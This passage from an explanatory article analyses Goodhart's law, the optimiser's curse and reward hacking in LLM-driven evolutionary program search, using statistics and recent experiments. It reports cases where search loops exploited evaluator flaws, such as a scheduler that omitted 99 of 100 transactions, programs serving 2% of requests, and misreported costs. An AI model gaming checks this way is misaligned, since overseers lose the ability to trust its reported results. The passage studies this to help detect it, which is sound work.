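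In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches a region where the score no longer follows the true value. Suppose a data-centre simulator is based on records in which the machines were never more than 80% full. A search for schedulers that need fewer machines might find one that fills them to 99%. The simulator would give it an excellent score, but in the real data centre the jobs would run out of memory. *Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal type as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply.

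Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a measure without changing what made it informative. For example, careful programmers might comment and test their code, so that well-commented programs have fewer bugs. An evaluator that gives points for comments would then rank programs written by people fairly well. But a language model can add comments to a program without testing it, which raises the score without fixing any bugs.

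Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. If the data centre's users learn that the new scheduler starts short jobs first, they may describe their long jobs as short. A generator that pursued its own goal and knew how the evaluator worked could cause the same kind of failure.

Only this last type needs an agent whose goals differ from those of the people who chose the score. Manheim and Garrabrant treat evolutionary selection as one of the pressures that produce regressional and extremal effects, so both can occur in a search loop even if nothing in it has a goal.

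### The optimiser's curse

The regressional type is the easiest to calculate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average.

The proof is short. Call the candidate with the highest score the winner, and compare it with the candidate that is truly best. The winner's score *S* is at least as high, and its true value *V* is at most as high. Therefore

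$$S_{\text{winner}} - V_{\text{winner}} \;\ge\; S_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{best}}$$

If the scores are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, because the errors do not affect which candidate is truly best. The left-hand side, the amount by which the winner's score exceeds its true value, must therefore average at least zero.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose every candidate is worth exactly 0 and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. As before, the best of *n* scores is below *s* with probability Φ(*s*)ⁿ, where Φ(*s*) is the chance that a single score is below *s*. The average best score is then about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The search would appear to make steady progress, but the increase comes entirely from error.

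Usually some candidates really are better than others. If true values are also normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, selection favours both good candidates and lucky ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general rule for dividing a score between the two. When the means are zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

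With equal variances, half of any score is real.

| Candidates | Best score if all are worth 0 | Best score if true values vary | True value of that winner |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The best of 1,000 candidates is worth only half its score but is still far better than an average candidate, and more search keeps finding better ones. Regressional Goodhart by itself makes the results of a search worth less than their scores, but it doesn't make them harmful. Larger errors make search less efficient. If the errors were three times as large as the differences in true value, the best of 1,000 would score about 10 and be worth about 1.

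The disappointment is smaller when the best candidate stands out. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart. Someone who picks the highest estimate chooses the best option 73% of the time. The 2006 paper gave the average disappointment as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it to 0.54 after a consultant found a mistake in the simulation. So as the gaps between the true values widen, the disappointment shrinks much more slowly than they first reported.

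Shared errors also weaken the curse. If an evaluator tests every program on the same unusually easy set of workloads, all the scores are too high, but the error gives no candidate an advantage. Program search often has some of this protection because it usually runs its candidates on the same tests.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with a prior estimate of what candidates are typically worth. Suppose one program scores 3.0 in a test with an error variance of 1, and another scores 2.5 in a more careful test with an error variance of 0.1. By the rule above, they are worth about 1.5 and 2.3, so the program with the lower score is the better choice. When every score is equally noisy, the correction lowers the estimates but doesn't change which program ranks first.

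Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the probabilities for this correction would come from. For a noisy timing test, someone can run the same program many times and measure how much the result varies. Repeated runs don't work for a flawed simulator, which may give the same wrong answer every time.

### Heavy-tailed error

All of these figures assume normally distributed errors, which practically never reach ten standard deviations. Extreme values are still rare when errors are heavy-tailed, but they are much more common than under a normal distribution, and this can reverse the conclusion that more search helps.

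Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider a score that is the sum of a true value *V* and an error *X*, and ask what high-scoring candidates are worth as the threshold *t* rises. Their theorem assumes that *V* and *X* are independent and that *V* has a finite mean. It also assumes that *X* is subexponential, which means roughly that when two such errors have a very large sum, one of them is almost certainly responsible for nearly all of it. Finally, very large true values must be sufficiently rarer than very large errors: for some *p* > 1, *tᵖ* P(*V* > *t*)/P(*X* > *t*) must approach zero. Under these conditions,

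$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In the limit of increasingly strong search, the selected candidates are worth no more than candidates chosen at random, because an extreme score is much more likely to come from an enormous error on an ordinary program than from a moderately lucky error on a good one.

For example, suppose the error still has a standard deviation of 1 but follows a power law, so that an error ten times as large is about a thousand times as rare. (This is Student's *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled.) The best of ten candidates is worth about 1.1, much as before. The best of a million scores about 81 on average but is worth only about 0.06. With normal errors, the best of a million would score 6.9 and be worth 3.4.

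The true value therefore rises at first and then falls. In this example, a candidate that scores 3 is worth about 1.5 on average, while one that scores 10 is worth about 0.4. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly proves that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true value, the score and the true value are negatively correlated among the highest scores.

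Kwa and colleagues prove that the opposite happens when the error's tail is thin enough. If the error *X* satisfies P(*X* > *t* + 1)/P(*X* > *t*) → 0 as *t* grows, as normal errors do, and true values have no upper limit, then the expected true value grows without limit as the threshold rises. An exponential tail lies between the cases the two theorems cover. If the error has such a tail, the true value is normal, and both have standard deviation 1, the expected true value approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

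Both theorems require the error to be independent of the true value, which is often doubtful. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad candidates but noisy for those with true values between −1 and 1. Even though this noise is normally distributed, the highest scores go to mediocre candidates with large errors. As selection gets stronger, the true value of the selected candidates approaches 1, not 0 as they write, because the best of the mediocre candidates need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The example still supports their point, since an exact score would have let the true value grow without limit.

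To find out whether real scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined reward models, neural networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. They scored 16,000 pieces of text from a language model with one reward model, and 30,000 random sequences with each of two reward models. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, although the result for one set of random sequences was ambiguous. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none large enough to cause the catastrophic result. This is reassuring about those models, but much less so about evaluators written in code, where a bug can produce a score of any size.

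The paper's main results concern training, in which developers often penalise a model for diverging from its original behaviour. If the error is heavy-tailed, the model can raise its average score without limit while its divergence stays close to zero, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous error. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids this severe failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because the winning score grows no faster than a power of log *n*. This limits the size of the score, but not how much of it is error. An error whose tail shrinks like e^(−√x) belongs to this class and is also subexponential, so very strong selection can still return candidates that are no better than average.

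### Exploits as rare candidates

A code evaluator with a bug may be right about nearly every program and completely wrong about a few. We can therefore treat evaluator exploits as rare candidates. If each new candidate is an exploit with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent candidates include at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each candidate independently has a probability *p* = 1/10,000 of exploiting a flaw in the evaluator, the chance that at least one does is 1% for 100 candidates and 63% for 10,000. A programmer who tests the evaluator on 100 candidates will probably see no sign of a problem, but a full search of 10,000 will probably find an exploit. A single exploit can decide the result, because the selection rule keeps whatever scores highest.

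Suppose that, in the earlier example with normally distributed values and errors, one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit that scores higher than any program that isn't an exploit, but whose value is 0, the same as an average program's.

| Candidates | Chance of at least one exploit | Average true value of the winner |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
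| 10,000 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | almost 0 |

The true value peaks at a little under 1,000 candidates. Ten times as much search loses about half the benefit, and a hundred times as much loses almost all of it. The score never falls, so nobody could find the peak by watching the score.

In an evolutionary loop, the candidates are not independent, and exploits can be much easier to find than the formula implies. For example, an exploit might need two changes, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Independent sampling would need about a million candidates to find both together. But if the first change slightly raises the score by itself, the loop stores that program and shows it to the generator again. The second change may then appear after about another thousand candidates, for a total of about 2,000. If neither change raises the score without the other, selection does not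 reduce the number of candidates needed in this way.

### Measured curves of true reward

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made the best-known measurements of this rise and fall in 2022. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they selected answers by the proxy score and measured the gold reward of those answers.

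They plotted the results against *d*, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, which for best-of-n grows roughly with the logarithm of *n*. The gold reward in best-of-n followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the reward would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 samples. It would still be 1.16 at 60,000 samples and would not return to zero until about 200 billion.

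Gao and colleagues chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on searches of up to 60,000, where it predicted the results well. This makes the curve more convincing than one fitted to all the data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores remained useful under stronger search. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Two language models of different sizes peaked at almost the same divergence.

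They also trained models by reinforcement learning, which followed a different curve and needed far more divergence to reach the same reward. They concluded that divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

Regressional Goodhart cannot explain the downturn under the normal model, in which a higher score always means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Their example is a reward model that learns to score longer answers higher and continues to do so past the point where length helps. Kwa and colleagues suggest a compatible explanation, that the errors depended on the true value, which would explain why true value still declined when scores did not have heavy tails.

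The experiment is limited because the gold reward was itself a model's score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are easy to check. Accuracy rose and then fell as best-of-n chose from more answers.

Recent theory has mostly confirmed the pattern and clarified when it occurs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can perform optimally if the generator produces good answers often enough and *n* is chosen well, but that a large *n* leads to reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which too much selection must reduce the true reward, and gives a method for choosing when to stop. According to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), the outcome of selection depends heavily on how the proxy scores are distributed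 near their maximum. The paper calls a bounded score heavy-tailed if many answers come close to the maximum, but Kwa and colleagues use the term quite differently.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data in their original work but found no explicit law for its effect.

Applying their curve directly to program search would be risky. A reward model is slightly wrong about almost everything, and the gold reward in their curve declined gently. An evaluator with a rare bug is more likely to produce the sudden collapse seen in the table of exploits. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites reinforcement-learning experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed.

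### Whether a proxy can be impossible to exploit

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy for the true reward is safe to optimise to any degree. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks one policy, or way of behaving, above another when the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and bedroom is not hackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never scores a worse plan for the owner above a better one.

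The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this plan scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's true reward. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the worse plan gets the higher proxy score. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when all policies are allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward is constant.

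"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that an imperfect but unhackable proxy exists for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. Programs below a fixed length form a finite set, so a search over them could in principle use a simplified score safely. But the theorem does not make any particular evaluator safe, and finding such a score requires knowing much about the true one. The paper's stricter result, about policies that include chance, applies more naturally to training a generator on scores, because a generator is such a policy.

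Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since a proxy counts as hackable even if no search would ever find the misleading pair. They stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking as optimisation that leaves the true reward lower than under a base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this test as less strict. If the base policy is a single sample from the generator, the illustrative curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would show no reward hacking by this test until about 200 billion samples, although the true reward starts to fall after 1,400. Papers that use different definitions can therefore disagree about whether a search hacked its reward, even if they agree on every measurement.

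### When stronger search does no harm

With an exact evaluator, such as the one for cap sets, the score has no errors for search to select, so extra search only uses more computing time. But the code has to be exact as well as the definition of the score. A packing evaluator might allow overlaps of up to a millionth to accommodate rounding. This makes no practical difference while programs improve the total by hundredths, but it can determine which program scores highest once their totals differ by only millionths.

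Search on an inexact score can also remain safe if the errors are independent of the true value and have thin tails. In many problems, such as packing, the true value has a maximum. As a search approaches that maximum, the recorded score may keep rising through error alone. The score then overestimates the quality of the packing without the packing itself getting worse.

If the search space contains no exploits, *p* is zero and the formula gives zero for any number of candidates. A priority function for cap sets has no obvious way to get an undeserved high score from a correct evaluator, whereas an unrestricted program might have many. Restricting what candidates can do may therefore help, though it may also rule out good solutions.

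It is hard to show by sampling that *p* is zero. If someone inspects 10,000 independent candidates and finds no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a search through a million candidates would come across about 300 exploits.

### A wrong score and a wrong goal

These calculations hold even if no part of the system wants anything, so a system can return an exploit without wanting to cheat. The 63% chance of an exploit applies to best-of-n with a one-line selection rule, even if the generator has no information about the score when it writes its programs.

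Correcting the evaluator and rerunning the search can help to distinguish a wrong score from a system that pursues a wrong goal. If only the score was wrong, the new run will favour programs that don't exploit the evaluator, because nothing in the loop retains a preference for the old exploit. But if the generator had trained on the flawed scores, as EvoTune's model trains on the results of its searches, it might keep writing exploits after the correction. The flawed scores would then have changed the generator's behaviour, and perhaps given it a wrong goal.

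A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. The agent trained on red doors could have learned to reach red things even though its reward measured exactly what its designers wanted. Improving how those doors were scored would not have revealed the mistake.

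## Controlled experiments on program search

If the search loop as a whole is the optimiser, it should find better programs than its language model finds alone on the same budget. If exploits are rare among candidate programs, larger searches should return more of them. Researchers have begun to test both predictions, mostly in 2026, by running search systems repeatedly on the same tasks and comparing them with simpler procedures.

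### What the loop adds to its language model

The best score at the end of a run doesn't show how much the search contributed. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes a loop that ran overnight on a home computer, cost 27.72 US dollars in model calls, and beat ten records for packing between 101 and 114 circles in a square. But the starting program had already beaten all ten before the language model proposed any changes. The next 14 rounds raised the combined score on the experiment's 12 packing problems from 59.39 to 59.98, or about 1%. At least three-quarters of the improvement on the old records came from the starting program.

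Novikov and colleagues measured the loop's contribution to AlphaEvolve by removing the feedback and keeping everything else, so that every prompt contained the same initial program. Averaged over three runs, AlphaEvolve did much worse without evolution on both tasks they tried, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. This is direct evidence that the loop matters, though it comes from the system's own developers and covers only two tasks. The comparison may also slightly understate what the model can do without feedback, since a weak program in every prompt could hold it back more than no program at all.

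Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested two simpler procedures, best-of-n and one we can call sequential sampling. In sequential sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, then gets a random selection of those that ran without error before it writes the next batch. Both procedures use the scores only at the end, to choose the best program.

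One experiment compared sequential sampling and best-of-n with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Each method had $20 of model calls per problem and the same minimal instructions. Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and best-of-n did so on four.

Those totals include two problems on which all three methods got the same result. On the other seven, ShinkaEvolve beat best-of-n on five and sequential sampling on three, and lost on the rest. So evolution usually did better than independent samples, but no better than a procedure that gave the model feedback without selecting by score. Some of the benefit that people attribute to selection may come from letting the model read and rework its earlier programs.

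The comparison is rough because the experiment included only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. In a separate experiment, Oved and colleagues found that EvoX was the worst of three strategies on one task when they compared one run of each, but the best when they compared forty.

A budget of 20 dollars is also small for this kind of work. On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, ShinkaEvolve found an arrangement of 402 spheres and the two simpler methods found 438, but AlphaEvolve had found 593. AlphaEvolve's prompts contained more expert knowledge, and its budget, which Google has not published, was probably much larger. The simple methods kept up with evolutionary search on a small budget, but this doesn't show they could have set AlphaEvolve's records.

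Gideoni and colleagues found similar results outside mathematics. They tested the methods on ten machine-learning competitions, with a limit of 24 hours each. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an evolutionary system designed for such competitions, on six of them, while best-of-n matched or beat it on only two. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems. However, each method generated only 50 programs per problem, which may be too few for selection to help.

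Some results favour evolution more clearly. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system and tests versions of it with parts removed. In packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, a naive baseline eventually matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. The versions that beat AlphaEvolve were those that relied on showing the model other programs for inspiration. This agrees with the good results of sequential sampling, which also shows the model several earlier programs.

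### Search and sampling at equal cost

Comparing search methods by their number of evaluations can make evolution look better than it is, because its prompts contain earlier programs, which makes them longer and more expensive. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution with independent sampling by the number of tokens each uses. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.

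The analysis covered 600 runs of 200 rounds each, with 40 runs for each combination of three strategies and five tasks. The strategies were OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, which adapts its search as it runs. Each proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. A system could therefore draw about six independent samples with the tokens needed for one evolutionary proposal.

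Two of the tasks, circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, were mathematical. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three tasks came from computer systems. PRISM schedules requests to language models, Cloudcast plans cheap ways to send data to many places, and transaction scheduling orders database operations so that they finish quickly.

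The table shows evolution's best score divided by the best score from independent sampling for the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three strategies, and a ratio above 1 means evolution did better.

| Task | gpt-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | gemini-2.5-flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heilbronn | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not tested |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not tested |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | not tested | 1.53–1.59 |
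| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | not tested | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | not tested | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini, the model in the main experiment, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and strategy. Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolutionary systems is often an artefact of how researchers measure the resources used, but their own figures suggest that this matters less than they conclude. The average ratio was 1.09 when both methods made the same number of proposals, and it fell only to 1.07 when they used the same number of tokens. Removing programs that exploited the evaluator made a far bigger difference in one case, where the ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

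A small percentage improvement can also require a lot of optimisation. AlphaEvolve's record for packing 26 circles improved the previous best by less than 0.1%, so a 4% advantage on that task is large. The last doubling of the number of independent samples raised the best packing score by 0.00%, so more sampling might never have made up the difference.

On the Heilbronn problem, the last doubling of the number of independent samples raised the score by 1.37%. If every further doubling helped as much, independent sampling would need about 15 to 18 more doublings, or at least 30,000 times as many samples, to catch up with evolution. The gain from each doubling would probably shrink, which would raise the number of samples needed.

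The comparison also stopped early, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. There were only 8,000 independent samples for each task, so the researchers could use only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. How much the loop adds depends on the model as well as the task, which is another reason for caution. On Cloudcast, evolution was about level with sampling when both used gpt-5-mini, but more than 50% ahead when both used gemini-2.5-flash.

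### What changes during a run

These comparisons don't show how a search reaches its results. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the programs that evolutionary systems write during a search. Their dataset, EvoTrace, contains the programs, prompts and scores from each round of 121 runs. The runs used OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA, a system that writes down lessons from earlier attempts to guide later ones. The runs covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems, with five language models and 100 rounds per run.

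Most of the programs in a run were not ancestors of the final best one. The typical line of descent from the starting program to the best one had only six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. A program outside that line can still influence what the model writes when it appears in a prompt. Runs usually made a few large improvements, followed by long periods with none.

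Pelleriti and colleagues also used a language model to sort every edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type changed the numbers in a program, such as a step size or the number of attempts. Changes to the structure of an algorithm were less common but had about 1.55 times the odds of raising the score. Edits that added an outside software library seemed to help even more, with 3.58 times the odds. That figure is less reliable because this was the only type for which the model's labels didn't consistently match a human reviewer's.

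In a typical run, about 30% of the lines added to programs were identical to lines that the same lineage had deleted earlier, usually about five rounds before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. An identical line doesn't always mean a repeated idea, since a closing bracket or a common command can return as part of an unrelated change. Still, the pattern suggests that the loops kept retrying ideas they had abandoned. Someone planning the whole search would probably keep notes on what had failed, but a prompt that contains only surviving programs leaves out much of that history.

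### Tuning and repeating the improvements

To find out how much of the later progress came from adjusting numbers, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 programs from partway through mathematical runs. They asked a language model which numbers in each program could vary and over what range. They then tuned those numbers with only 24 evaluations per program, using Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses the results so far to predict which settings are worth trying next.

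Tuning improved 22 programs, left 8 unchanged and made 6 worse. For 15 of the programs, the researchers also compared the tuned score with the best score the original run eventually reached, and tuning matched or beat it in 13 cases. The largest difference was on a Heilbronn problem, where the evolutionary run had reached 0.521 after 100 rounds and one of its intermediate programs scored 0.886 after tuning.

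In these runs, a simple numerical optimiser could replace much of the language model's later work, but the earlier rounds were still needed to produce the programs it tuned. AlphaEvolve's search mode divides the work similarly.

Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether they could repeat a run's breakthroughs. They chose 36 rounds in which a run had found a new best program and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. The researchers conclude that the improvements were broadly reproducible.

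That conclusion doesn't follow from the 76% figure, which compares whole scores and not the improvement over the previous best. In the five-circle packing example, the third round raised the best score from 1.04 to 1.10. A new program that reached 76% of 1.10 would score 0.84, well below the 1.04 that the loop already had.

We would expect this result if the breakthroughs were partly luck. The researchers chose these programs because they had scored unusually well, so another attempt from the same prompt should usually do worse. The prompt made good programs more likely, but the loop also had to detect an unusually good one and keep it. This supports the view that the model and the selection rule produce the improvement together.

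### What people and better models contribute

People can improve a search's result far more by reformulating the problem than by running the search for longer. Gideoni and colleagues showed this with an uncertainty inequality, a problem in mathematical analysis where the aim is to find a function that gives the smallest possible number. The best known value had been 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reduced it to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem so that the search covered more functions and was easier to optimise. With the new version, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the one from the original searches.

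Advice in the prompt can also affect results. When Gideoni and colleagues gave ShinkaEvolve expert hints about circle packing, it matched its best published result in all three runs, compared with one of three when it had minimal instructions. This is weak evidence by itself, because even if the hints made no difference, a result this favourable would occur about one time in five.

Georgiev and colleagues report a more striking example, in which they used AlphaEvolve to search for small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite grid such that every point in the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a *q* by *q* grid, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about *q*^(3/2) points, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found much smaller sets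 and eventually matched the size in the hint.

Published research can supply missing ideas too. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes DeepEvolve, a system that searches the scientific literature before it changes a program. On a circle-packing task, evolution without this step raised the score from 0.389 to 2.735, and adding the step raised it to 2.981. On a task of predicting molecular properties, evolution alone raised the score only from 0.791 to 0.797, while adding the literature search raised it to 0.815.

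A better model can reduce the amount of search needed. Georgiev and colleagues compared a cheap and an expensive model on an autocorrelation inequality, another problem where the aim is to find a function with a small score. The cheap model needed about twice as many model calls to make the same progress. But the expensive one cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so the cheap model was much better value. It beat the best published result for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so extra search apparently could not make up for a weaker model there.

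They also varied the number of parallel threads, which propose and test programs at the same time. AlphaEvolve beat the published result much sooner with 20 threads than with 2, but it used more model calls in total. The threads shared their best constructions, but each started its next attempt without the results of attempts still running in the others, so parallel search lost some of the benefit of feedback.

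### High scores that do not hold up

More search is less useful if it only finds programs that do well on a particular test. Gideoni and colleagues saw this when they used search systems to design ways for a small language model to answer competition mathematics questions. Each design specified a series of calls to the model. The systems selected the designs that were most accurate on questions from 2024, and the researchers then tested those designs on questions from 2025.

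On the 2025 questions, accuracy fell by more than 10% for every design that an automated search had chosen, but by only about 5% for a simple design made by people, in which the model answered each question several times and the most common answer was used. Harder questions can explain at most part of the drop for the automated designs, because their accuracy was also lower than the search had recorded when the researchers tested them again on the 2024 questions, ten times instead of three.

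This is the optimiser's curse in a real program search. The winning designs scored well partly because they were good and partly by luck, and the luck did not carry over to later tests. Even a good design's score is noisy, because the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Reducing the standard deviation of the measured accuracy to half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, at more than 20 times the usual cost.

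Results on the programming-contest tasks in EvoTrace show a related problem, overfitting to the tests used for scoring. The search systems scored programs on public tests, but the contest's organisers used separate private tests for the final ranking. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the programs on the private tests for 30 combinations of run and task. For two of the four systems, gains on the public tests did not carry over to the private ones on at least 30% of their tasks.

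The results could differ sharply even on the same problem. In one case, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite improving its public score. This shows that a system's public score can rise while its private score falls sharply, but there were too few runs to show that one system is generally more likely to overfit.

### Whether more search finds more exploits

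An overfitted program may still do most of its job, but an evaluator exploit can avoid the job almost entirely. Oved and colleagues found a clear example in the transaction-scheduling task. A program had to put three sets of 100 database transactions into an order that would let them finish quickly. The evaluator calculated the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1 + \text{finishing time}}$$

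The evaluator checked that a schedule contained no repeated transactions, but not that it included every transaction. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each set and left out the other 99. Its finishing time was 46, which gave it a score of 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

Two of the 40 AdaEvolve runs found this exploit. If someone picks *k* of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the two is

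$$1 - \frac{(40-k)(39-k)}{40 \times 39}$$

| Number of runs | Chance of including the exploit |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 15% |
| 10 | 44% |
| 20 | 76% |
| 40 | 100% |

Oved and colleagues report that researchers usually run these systems once, sometimes up to three times. A study of that size would probably miss the flaw in the evaluator. Someone who ran the system 40 times to get a better schedule would find the exploit, and might mistake it for a large improvement if they didn't check the program.

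The table describes these 40 runs and is less useful for predicting new ones. Two of the 40 runs found the exploit, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 17% at the 95% confidence level. The chance that at least one of ten new runs would find it could therefore be as low as 6% or as high as 84%.

The table also doesn't show that evolution finds exploits more easily than independent sampling, because the chance would rise with the number of attempts under either method. The token comparison, which appears to use the same evolutionary runs, gives weak evidence that evolution does. Its ratio of 5.06 implies that the best of 8,000 independent programs scored only about 4,200, so none of them used the full exploit. AdaEvolve also made about 8,000 proposals across its 40 runs, and two of those runs found the exploit. But if both methods were equally likely to find it, there would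 be a one-in-four chance that both discoveries came from AdaEvolve.

Evolution may have an advantage here because an evolutionary loop can build up this kind of exploit in steps. Omitting even a few transactions can shorten the schedule and raise the score. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 of the 100 transactions in one set and scored 4,973, while EvoX's best program scheduled all 100 and scored 4,386.

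Selection can also make an exploit spread once a run has found it. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, Oved and colleagues found that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of the run's candidates matched the exploit's score. The loop was no longer searching for better schedules and mostly produced variations on the exploit.

More runs mattered more than more rounds in this case. AdaEvolve reached its best result on the task within 40 rounds, and the remaining 160 added nothing. The exploit was hard to find in most runs, but a run could find it early.

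The risk also varied greatly between evaluators. On PRISM, the best program in 22 of 120 runs answered only 2% of the requests, although a separate check removed these programs from the comparison. In two of the 113 Cloudcast runs that the researchers could check, the best program sent none of the required data, and in another two, it misreported the cost. The researchers found no exploits in the 120 circle-packing runs or the 120 Heilbronn runs, where the evaluators checked the finished constructions directly.

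The choice of model also mattered. When the researchers repeated the transaction-scheduling task with gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction. None used the exploit, even though the evaluator still had the flaw that allowed it.

These experiments are too small to reveal very rare exploits. They also use few tasks, with heavy overlap between studies. Circle packing and the Heilbronn problem appear in several of the studies, so their results are not fully independent evidence about program search in general.

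None of the studies directly tests whether a system has goals. The transaction-scheduling loop would keep the one-transaction program whether the language model had left out the other transactions by mistake or had deliberately exploited the evaluator. Oved and colleagues rescored their existing programs but did not rerun the search with a corrected evaluator. A rerun could have helped to distinguish a wrong score from a wrong goal.

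## Reported cases of search exploiting its evaluator

Reports of evaluator exploits go back more than forty years, long before language models wrote the candidates. Most come from researchers who noticed a suspiciously good score while building or using a search system. The cases cover many kinds of problem, unlike the transaction-scheduling runs, which came from a planned series of experiments. A few include evidence about whether the generator exploited the score intentionally.

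### Eurisko

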